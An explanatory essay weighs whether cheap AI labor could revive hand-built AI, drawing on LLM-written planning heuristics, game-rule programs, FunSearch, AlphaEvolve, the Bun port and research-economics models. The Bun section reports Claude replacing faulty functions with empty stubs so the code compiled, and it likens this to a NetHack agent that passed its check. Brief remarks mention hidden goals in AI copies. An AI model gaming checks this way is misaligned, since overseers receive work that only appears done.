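A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a robot arm moves one block at a time until the stacks match a target. The program searches through possible actions, guided by a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain. Researchers have written general heuristics that work on any planning problem. A heuristic written for one type of problem can guide the search better, but an expert has to write a new one for each type.

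Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write these specialized heuristics as Python programs. They took eight types of problem, called domains, from a 2023 planning competition, and did the following for each:

1. They gave the model a formal description of the domain, two sample tasks, hand-written heuristics for two other domains, part of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes.
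2. They sent the same prompt 25 times and collected 25 programs.
3. They ran the planner with each program on 99 training tasks, allowing five minutes per task.
4. They kept the program that solved the most tasks, and settled ties by speed.
5. They tested that program on 90 new tasks, which were generally much larger. The largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

A bad heuristic could waste time but couldn't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner itself works out which actions are legal.

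The strongest programs came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For every block that isn't resting where the goal requires, its Blocksworld heuristic adds

2 × (number of blocks on top of it + 1)

to the estimate. A misplaced block in the arm's grip adds 1. Suppose that block A is on the table, B is on A and C is on B, and the goal is the same stack upside down, with C at the bottom.

| Action | Estimate afterward |
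|---|---|
| None yet | 6 (for A) + 4 (for B) + 2 (for C) = 12 |
| Lift C | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Put C on the table | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Lift B | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Put B on C | 2 |
| Lift A | 1 |
| Put A on B | 0 |

Reversing the stack takes six actions, so the first estimate is double the true number. The formula counts C three times, once for itself and once for each block beneath it. The overestimate does no harm here, because the search only compares the estimates for different situations, and every correct action lowers the estimate. The heuristic can also be too low, because it adds nothing for a block that sits on the correct block when that lower block still has to move.

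Corrêa and colleagues compared R1's heuristics with hand-written and learned ones:

| Source of the heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristic | Python | 120 |
| People (FF, a widely used general heuristic) | Python | 243 |
| People (FF) | C++ | 295 |
| People (the best of six general heuristics) | C++ | 324 |
| A learning method trained on each domain | C++ | 371 |
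| DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

R1's heuristics did this well despite running in an unoptimized Python planner, which is much slower than the C++ planner. Their lead over the learned heuristics is too small to be meaningful, and the results varied a lot by domain. In Transport, a delivery problem, R1's heuristic solved 59 tasks and the learned one solved 28. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, R1's heuristic solved 30 and the best hand-written one solved 43.

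The hand-written heuristics in the comparison were all general-purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that R1 can beat an expert who writes for a single domain. Corrêa and colleagues point out that in Blocksworld, for example, a program can always succeed by taking every stack apart and building the goal from the table up. R1 wrote a separate heuristic for each domain, which people had often not done because it took too much effort.

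The 25 attempts at a domain cost about 77 cents with R1, which would pay for less than half a minute of a person's work at the $200,000 a year used earlier. Model charges for the whole study were about $7. Checking the programs probably cost more than writing them. Running 25 programs on 99 tasks, at up to five minutes per task, could take 206 processor-hours, or about $10 at an assumed 5 cents an hour. These figures exclude the researchers' work on the prompt, which they developed on ten other domains and can now reuse.

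### The rules of a game as a program

A chess program needs the rules of chess to try out moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of ten games as Python programs, which they call code world models. Four of the games were new, so Gemini could not have seen code for them in training. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program has to compute: the legal moves, the position after a move, whose turn it is, each player's payoff at the end and what each player can see. A standard search method can then use the program to play the game without further training.

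Gemini received the written rules of each game and records of five games played with random moves. The researchers' software turned every recorded move into tests. Given the position and the move, Gemini's program had to reproduce the next position, the legal moves and the reward. When the program failed a test, Gemini received the error message and wrote a corrected version. The software kept several versions of the program. For the next repair, it usually chose one that already passed many tests or that Gemini had seldom revised.

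In card games, a player can't see the opponent's hand, so Gemini also wrote a program that guesses the hidden events so far, such as which cards the dealer gave out. The software tested each guess by running it through the game's rules and comparing the result with what the player had seen.

Some sets of rules took far more attempts than others. The table covers the five games with hidden information. (For gin rummy, the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures.)

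| Game | Average calls to Gemini | Tests passed, recorded games | Tests passed, new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker | 4.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of War (new) | 144 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500, apparently the limit | 78–84% | 75–79% |

Lehrach and colleagues blame gin rummy's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another.

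Each program then played Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which chose its moves directly. The programs used a search with 1,000 simulations per move. They won in all five games without hidden information and won or drew level in four of the others, losing only at Hand of War. The gin rummy result means little, because Gemini was a very weak opponent there. A better test of the rules Gemini wrote was to play the programs against the same search running on correct, hand-written code for each game. In the five games without hidden information, neither side clearly came out ahead, so Gemini's rules were about as useful as a programmer's. None of the opponents was a network trained for the game, as AlphaZero was for chess, so the experiment doesn't show how the programs would compare with one.

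Writing the rules once also saves compute, much as the hand-written skills did in NetHack. A few calls to the language model produce rules that an ordinary processor can use to play any number of games, while a model that chooses moves directly has to run at every turn. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment with tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In Connect Four, the AI-written rules with search won 29 games and lost one against the same language model playing directly. The model calls for the whole paper cost about $2.

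A program can pass its checks and still lose, which is the warning in that paper's title. The rules written for Hand of War passed every test on the recorded games but failed about 2% of the tests on new ones. Five random games may never reach the positions that matter in serious play. Search can make such errors worse because it looks for the highest-scoring line of play. If a faulty rule awards a win too easily, the search will tend to choose moves that lead to that win.

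### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's 2023 system, FunSearch, used a similar method to look for programs better than any that people had written. Users write a skeleton of the solution, with one function left open, and a program that scores solutions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the search loop in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch puts two earlier versions of the function into a prompt, favoring those with high scores, and asks Codey, a Google language model trained on code, for a better one. It runs and scores the new version, then stores it if it works. The results took about a million attempts.

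One task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest such set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest set previously found had 496. FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512. The program's hand-written skeleton took the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. FunSearch wrote only the function that assigns the priorities.

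FunSearch also improved on best fit, a standard hand-written rule for bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. Best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from that rule and found one that uses the fullest bin only when the item would nearly fill it. Otherwise the new rule generally picks a roomier bin, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. The table gives the extra bins used, compared with a theoretical minimum.

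| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard set | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest standard set | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 100,000 simulated items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The new rule is only a few lines of code and takes hardly any computation to run. It is also readable, unlike Quinlan's decision tree for the chess master. On a problem related to cap sets, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result, so some of the credit belongs to the human experts who studied the output.

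AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch worked on a single function of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. It used two models stronger than FunSearch's, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The stronger models presumably explain part of the reduction in attempts. If so, compute used to train the models replaced compute used to run the search. But AlphaEvolve's prompts also contained much more information about the problem and earlier attempts.

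AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, takes 49. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve set records for 14 kinds of matrix multiplication, a problem researchers had already worked on with a more specialized AI system. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also wrote a better scheduling rule for Google's data centers and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

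People still had to define each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code, the programmer supplies expert instructions, a starting program and an evaluator to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. This work resembles writing rubrics for reinforcement learning.

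The method is becoming more widely available. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Even with free software, the evaluator still takes months of work.

### The Bun port

The best evidence on the price of AI-written code at a commercial scale comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

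Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he had it translate all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, and after that worked through the failing tests until Bun's entire test suite passed on six platforms. The process took 11 days, most of which Sumner spent watching the output and adjusting instructions.

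At Anthropic's list prices, the computation cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At $200,000 per person-year, their work would have cost $600,000. With 11 working days of Sumner's time, worth about $9,000, the AI-assisted port cost about $174,000, or 29% as much. By this calculation, the port saved money unless engineers could have done the job in under 0.87 person-years, less than a third of Sumner's estimate.

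The calculation omits later work, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 faults that the port introduced. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and he did not measure the engineers' time or the quality of what they would have written. The new version does seem to be in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found it inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

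Porting suits AI unusually well because a working program already exists. Each Zig file specified almost exactly what its Rust replacement should do, and the test suite made over a million checks on each main platform. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. The $165,000 doesn't include the original program and its tests, which took about five years to build. For a new program of the same length, somebody would have to decide what it should do and how to check it.

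Some mistakes got through these checks. In one case, Claude copied a line that both performs an action and checks the result. In Zig the line always runs, but Rust's compiler removes it from release builds, so the action never happens. Earlier, when Sumner had asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. The code then compiled without doing the work, much as the NetHack agent passed its check for the Oracle. Sumner solved this problem by changing the reviewers' instructions.

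He adds that the Bun team would never have stopped other development for a year to do the port by hand. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing crashes one at a time. The $600,000 is therefore a hypothetical cost for the labor that AI replaced, and nobody would have spent it.

### When a model can do the programmer's work

All of these projects could check programs automatically at low cost, so the builders could generate many and discard the bad ones. For instance, 8.5% of R1's heuristics crashed on every training task, but each cost only 3 cents and nobody had to read it. The check also has to distinguish between degrees of failure if the model is to improve a program gradually. FunSearch was unsuited to proving theorems because Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw no good way to score a partly correct proof. Bun had thousands of separate tests, so the number still failing was a good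 measure of progress.

The tasks also had solutions that fit into readable code. For example, a model can write a rule for packing bins because a good short rule exists. Nobody found a successful hand-written evaluation function for Go, and a perfect way to test candidates would not have helped if none existed.

The language model must also contain enough knowledge already. Corrêa and colleagues gave the same prompt and the same check to a much smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained to imitate R1. Of its heuristics, 64.5% crashed on every training task, and those selected solved 214 test tasks, compared with 243 for the hand-written FF heuristic in the same planner. FunSearch relied less on its model's knowledge. Its inventors think Codey contributed mainly varied working programs and an occasional good idea, which probably helps explain why FunSearch took a million attempts.

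Developers paid for this knowledge earlier, in training compute, and the people who wrote the training text supplied it. GPT-3's figures give a sense of the proportions. A network does about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, does about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each of 25 attempts at a heuristic takes 20,000 tokens, including the prompt, the attempts together take

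25 × 20,000 × 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 1.8 million sets of 25 attempts at writing a heuristic. GPT-3 was too weak to write these heuristics, and the models that can write them generally took more computation to train. A builder pays only 77 cents because millions of other users share the cost of training. Like Stockfish's small network, an AI-written heuristic needs little computation to run but depends on a lot of computation done beforehand.

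Expert systems meet these conditions unevenly. A language model has probably been trained on enough text about lungs to draft rules like PUFF's 55, and a program could check the draft against diagnosed cases. A specialist would still have to supply the diagnoses, as in the soybean study. R1 would have been harder, because few of Digital's constraints on how parts fit together were written down for a model to learn. Checking R1's output also took a team of six experts one to two hours per order. Cyc's staff would have needed an automatic way to check whether a common-sense assertion was true and in the right context, but that check would have required some of the knowledge they were trying to write down.

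The price of using a language model does not show how many expert hours it saves on such systems. Sumner's three person-years is an estimate of programmers' time on a port, and the planning and game experiments compared scores, not hours. To measure the saving, two teams could build the same rule base, one with a language model and one without, and record all the experts' time, including time spent choosing test cases and correcting rules that passed the tests but were wrong.

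## Whether cheap AI labor would bring hand-built AI back

Hand-written rules and machine learning competed mostly while human labor was scarce and computation was getting cheaper. If AI systems can do the work of programmers and specialists, computation will provide the labor too, and the supply of labor will grow with the supply of chips. Hand-built AI might then be worth building again, unless its problems had little to do with the price of labor.

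### Patel's question and Sutton's answer

In a September 2025 interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that after AGI, millions of AIs would work as researchers, and their number would grow as fast as computation. He said it might then make sense to have them build good old-fashioned AI by hand.

Sutton objected that the question assumes the problem is already solved. If we have AGI, he said, "Then we're done." Patel explained that he meant going from human-level to superhuman ability. Sutton answered that AI researchers who weren't superhuman would have no superhuman knowledge to pass on. Patel brought up AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which could beat any human player but would always lose to AlphaZero. Sutton thought this example supported his view, because AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. He saw no reason to bring in another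 agent's expertise when experience had worked so well.

Patel asked again whether adding complexity by hand would still be a false path with billions or trillions of AI researchers. Sutton said only that the bitter lesson might not apply to the future. He was more interested in whether an AI that gets more computing power should make itself more capable or run a copy of itself that studies something else and reports back. He didn't know, but he warned that whatever the copy brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals.

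Sutton therefore never quite answered the question about price. FunSearch is also a counterexample to his argument that ordinary AI researchers can't supply superhuman knowledge. Its language model, Codey, was not a superhuman mathematician, but FunSearch found a larger cap set than any mathematician had, because a program could score a million of Codey's attempts. The result was a short, readable rule, though Sutton could reply that it was found by search, one of the general methods he favors. His objection is stronger against AI researchers who only write down what they already know than against those who try out many rules and keep the ones that work.

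He has a similar objection to language models themselves. In the same interview, he described them as partly a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, rules that a language model writes from memory would only pass on human knowledge secondhand.

### What explicit rules could offer

The best argument for a return to hand-built AI is that expert systems such as PUFF and R1 worked well, and that their main drawback was the labor of building and maintaining them. Some people who write about AI safety online imagine a fleet of language models putting 1,000 subjective years of programming into a system over a weekend. That would be half the labor that went into Cyc over four decades.

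Some researchers are interested in having neural networks write expert systems because people could check the result. We can accept a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, since we can check every step. We can't check a chess move that way unless we play well ourselves, and we can't check a neural network's medical advice that way either. Testers can ask the network thousands of questions, but they can't try every possible one, and nobody can work out its future answers by reading its weights. If the network instead wrote an expert system, the testers could inspect the rules. To confirm that the system never recommends homeopathy, they could list every treatment that appears in the conclusion of a rule. They wouldn't have to trust the network that wrote the rules, as long as it couldn't hide a flaw that they would miss.

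This can help even if only part of the program is readable. A language model could write 1,000 short functions that each detect one feature of a chess position, such as whether White still has both bishops, and a small network could combine them. Reviewers would have less to decipher than in a large network that worked from the raw position. Stockfish's developers did something like this when they added threats as inputs, though they did it to make the program stronger, not more readable.

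Reading also takes labor, and humans would have to do it until people trust an AI to do the checking. Each of Cyc's 30 million assertions is readable, but one person reading them at ten seconds each would need about 42 working years to finish. That person would still not know what conclusions follow from the assertions in combination.

Explicit rules are also useful where examples are scarce. The length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the sun. If T is the year in Earth years and a is the distance as a multiple of Earth's, then

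T² = a³

For Mars, a is 1.52, so T is about 1.9. A program with this rule needs one measurement per planet. A network trained on thousands of observations of the inner planets might predict those planets well and still be badly wrong about Neptune, which is thirty times as far from the sun as Earth. Robots and workplace assistants also have limited data, because they can only collect examples as fast as things happen around them.

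Somebody has to find the rule first, however. AI programmers could propose and test many candidates, but a small set of examples can't reliably test that many. Suppose a useless rule has a one-in-ten chance of getting each case right. It would get five cases in a row right only once in 100,000 tries, so five correct cases are good evidence for a rule when few rules have been tried. But if AI programmers try a million useless rules, about ten will pass. With cheap labor and few examples, a builder therefore needs some other reason to believe a rule, such as an explanation of why it should hold.

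### Perception and unforeseen cases

Perception is the hardest case for hand-written rules. A 4K photograph is a grid of about 8.3 million pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A program that counts the palm trees in the picture has to start from about 25 million numbers, which change with the light, the camera and the distance. One tree may also hide half of another.

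To recognize a palm tree in an image, a programmer could write rules for edges and shades of green, then for trunks and fronds. But each rule would only make it more or less likely that the image showed a palm tree, and the program would have to combine thousands of rules with carefully chosen weights. A working program would look a lot like a neural network, and the easiest way to choose the weights would be to train them. Robot builders had the same trouble for decades when they tried to write rules for picking up objects in cluttered rooms.

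Cheap AI labor might not bring hand-built AI back, because the difficulty is explaining how to do a task, not finding enough workers who can do it. People recognize palm trees easily but can't say how. An AI could be in the same position, since a network that recognizes trees can't necessarily write down a procedure for doing so. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck would then return, with AI systems as the experts who can't explain how they do the task.

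In other fields, rules tend to fail on cases that nobody foresaw, and adding rules creates new ways for them to conflict. A system with n rules has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs of rules. R1's 2,500 rules made about 3.1 million pairs, and Cyc's 30 million assertions make about 4.5 × 10¹⁴. If every pair needed a check, a hundred times as much labor would support only ten times as many rules.

Most pairs are unrelated, though. Good programmers divide a program into parts they can understand separately, as WILLARD's builders did with its thirty storm-forecasting modules. Readers can also find what they need in an encyclopedia, even though nobody could hold all of it in mind. I doubt everyday knowledge divides up as neatly, because Cyc's staff had contexts to divide it up and still had to keep adding exceptions.

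Opponents make unforeseen cases more common. Someone who wants to fool a rule-based assistant can look for situations its rules don't cover, much as spammers changed their wording to get past Graham's filter. AI programmers could repair the rules quickly once somebody noticed the trick. Learned systems have this weakness too, as Brooks's taped stop sign shows.

Supporters of readable programs have a good reply to the argument that some tasks are too messy for rules. If no readable program can do a task, nobody will ever fully explain a network that does it, because a full explanation would amount to such a program. So anyone who hopes to understand how networks work should expect readable programs to be possible in principle. But finding one could take enormous labor, and the program might be slower than the network.

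Another, simpler objection, close to Sutton's, is that a model that can write a readable, generally intelligent program is presumably generally intelligent already. Builders would then get a system that they could check, and that might be cheaper to run, but no new ability.

### The earlier example with AI labor

The invented example from the first section shows what happens to prices when computation pays for the labor. The hand-built route took 10 person-years and 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the learned route took 1 person-year and 10²⁰ FLOP, for equally good programs. Suppose that an AI does a person-year of work by producing 10⁸ tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each. That is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per person-year, so the totals are:

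- Hand-built: 10 × (2 × 10¹⁹) + 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Learned: 2 × 10¹⁹ + 10²⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The learned route is still 40% cheaper, whatever the price of a FLOP, because that price multiplies both totals. When people did the work, cheaper chips favored learning because computation got cheaper while labor did not. Patel was therefore right that this advantage would disappear once AI did the work.

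The result now depends on how much computation each person-year of labor takes. If that amount is c, the hand-built route is cheaper when

10c + 10¹⁵ < c + 10²⁰

which means that c must be below about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| FLOP per person-year of AI labor | Hand-built route, FLOP | Learned route, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 1.01 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
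| 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10²³ | 4.01 × 10²² |

More efficient AI labor would bring hand-building back in this example unless training became more efficient at the same rate. If better methods cut both c and the training compute to a tenth, both routes would use a tenth as much compute, and the learned one would still use less than the hand-built one.

Real AI labor seems to cost far more than the example assumes. On chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and rent for $2 an hour, the example's 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would cost about $28. The Bun port cost $165,000 and replaced about three person-years of work by Sumner's estimate, which is $55,000 per person-year. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's list prices cover more than chips. The copies of Claude also spent many tokens reviewing one another's work and fixing errors. If the whole $55,000 had gone on chips at $2 an hour,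 a person-year would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, as in the last row. At that rate, training costs almost nothing compared with labor, and the learned route is ten times cheaper because it needs a tenth of the labor.

The same uncertainty affects the estimate for doing 1,000 years of programming in a weekend. The work would take about 290 chips and cost $28,000 at the example's rate, but it would cost $55 million at the Bun rate. It would also be difficult to divide up. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs almost 12 days to produce the 10⁸ tokens that represent one year of work, so finishing all 1,000 years in 48 hours would take about 5,800 copies working at once. Cycorp's output generally fell when it tried larger teams, though copies of one model may coordinate better than people do.

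A similar calculation compares Cyc with GPT-3. By one of Lenat's estimates, Cyc needed at least 100 million assertions before it could learn by reading. Writing them at the project's average rate would take about 6,700 person-years. At the example's rate, AI labor could do that work with less than half the computation used to train GPT-3. At the Bun rate, it would need about 860 times as much computation as GPT-3's training. Even at the example's rate, the trade would be a good one only if Lenat's estimate was right.

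Hand-built programs may also be cheaper to run. If the learned system needs 10⁹ more FLOP per use, the hand-built one makes up its disadvantage of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after

8 × 10¹⁹ / 10⁹ = 8 × 10¹⁰ uses.

An expert system for one company would never reach 80 billion uses, but a chatbot that answered one question a week for each of 900 million people would reach that number in about 20 months. One extra person-year of AI maintenance in each of five years would add 10²⁰ FLOP to the hand-built system's total and raise the crossover to 180 billion uses.

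The example simplifies in ways that could change the result. It assumes that the two programs are equally good, which is the main point in dispute for perception and common sense. It also leaves out the cost of human checking. One month of a person's time costs about $17,000 at the wage used earlier, while all ten person-years of AI labor cost $278 at the example's rate, so if people had to review the hand-built program carefully, their wages would be nearly its whole cost. The totals also exclude the cost of the computation that trained the AI programmers, which many users share, and of any examples that somebody had to collect for the learned route.

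### Using the labor to improve learning

Developers with plenty of AI labor could also use it to make learning methods more efficient, which would probably be easier than starting again with hand-written rules.

Employing a machine-learning researcher for $1 million a year costs about as much as buying 30 H100s, Nvidia chips that many AI companies use, or renting 57 of them for a year at $2 an hour each. Hiring another researcher to save money on computation is therefore worthwhile only if that person's ideas save more than $1 million a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $139 million at the rental price above.

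| Source of a year's research | Cost | Saving on the training run needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | $1 million | 0.7% |
| AI labor at the Bun rate | $55,000 | 0.04% |
| AI labor at the example's rate | $28 | 0.00002% |

If AI labor were cheap, companies would have a reason to make thousands of small improvements that aren't worth a researcher's time today, such as special code for one type of chip or one kind of data. Their systems would contain many more hand-built parts than current ones but would still be learning systems.

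The same choice is open to the builder in the invented example. Suppose that three more person-years of AI labor cut the learned route's training compute to a tenth. The total is then

4 × (2 × 10¹⁹) + 10¹⁹ = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is less than half the cost of the hand-built route. It also becomes harder for hand-building to win, because AI labor would now have to fall below about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per person-year instead of 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

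Sutton would presumably expect all these special parts to hinder better methods later. Researchers' attachment to their own approaches should matter less when an AI can rewrite a system cheaply, but complicated methods could still use extra computation less effectively.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a small test of this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

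Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved. Engineers have already tuned the code for a company's largest models, so it should contain less waste. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same task. But a program can run faster by making better use of a chip without doing fewer FLOP, so the 52 doesn't apply directly to the example above.

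In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for better ways to have a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. That is about $22.50 an hour, or $45,000 for a 2,000-hour year, close to the Bun figure. The two prices aren't quite comparable, since an agent's hour may accomplish more or less than a person's. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

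In both cases the AI labor went into improving learning systems. This is weak evidence about which use of the labor is better, because Anthropic sells a language model and has little reason to try building an expert system.

### How well labor replaces computation in AI research

AI researchers can save a lot of computation only if careful thought can replace some of the experiments that laboratories now run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company does its research as cheaply as it can, then

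ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. This is their baseline model. Their alternative, the frontier-experiments model, counts how many experiments on the scale of the newest models a company could afford.

| Data | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
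| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ can't be negative, and Whitfill and Wu treat the estimate of −0.10 as indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so in that version labor and computation are mild complements even in the baseline model, although Whitfill and Wu describe all the checks as giving similar answers.

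If labor became ten times cheaper relative to computation, a laboratory with a σ of 2.58 would use about 380 times as much labor per unit of computation. With a σ of 0.89, it would use about 8 times as much. With a σ of zero, it would use no more than before, because additional AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge it could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. They also had to estimate many wages from sources such as job postings. Throughout this period, computation was getting cheaper relative to labor, so the data don't include the change Patel asked about.

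In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experimental computation, with AI labor as a cheaper stand-in for people. They also ask whether AI's help with research is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no more staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

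- The percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale of model ability. They had almost no direct evidence on this.
- The number of index points that come with a given proportional gain in efficiency, about 6.5 for each unit of its natural logarithm.

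Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, a one-point improvement in a model has to raise research effort by at least 15%. To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues took Anthropic engineers' estimate that Claude had made them four times as productive. Between February 2025, when Claude Code came out with little measurable benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The fourth-fold gain therefore works out to

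4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

They expect AI to speed up some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose that training has two necessary parts with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A follows

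1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI improves A₂ a hundredfold and can't improve A₁, A rises to only 0.99, about double. AI would probably help most with the parts whose results a program can check easily, and language models have written good symbolic programs under the same conditions. The same jobs would therefore be the easiest for AI labor whether builders wanted better learning methods or better rules.

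People may limit progress in a similar way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and there are L human researchers, total research effort can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − 0.61))

however much AI labor is available. With half the tasks automated, the limit is about 6 times what the people could do alone. With 90% automated, it is about 370 times.

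Automating more tasks also spreads the same chips over more work, so AI labor has to become more efficient too. Tadepalli finds that, with fixed staff and fixed chips, automation and efficiency both advance fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI labor becomes more efficient, since published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. These efficiency gains would also lower c, the computation per person-year in the invented example. Tadepalli's model includes only the computation that runs the AI researchers, so it would overstate the chance of acceleration if Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model is right.

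Checking is one of the tasks people still do. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. Readable rules would add to that work, because people would have to read them to know whether they could trust the system.
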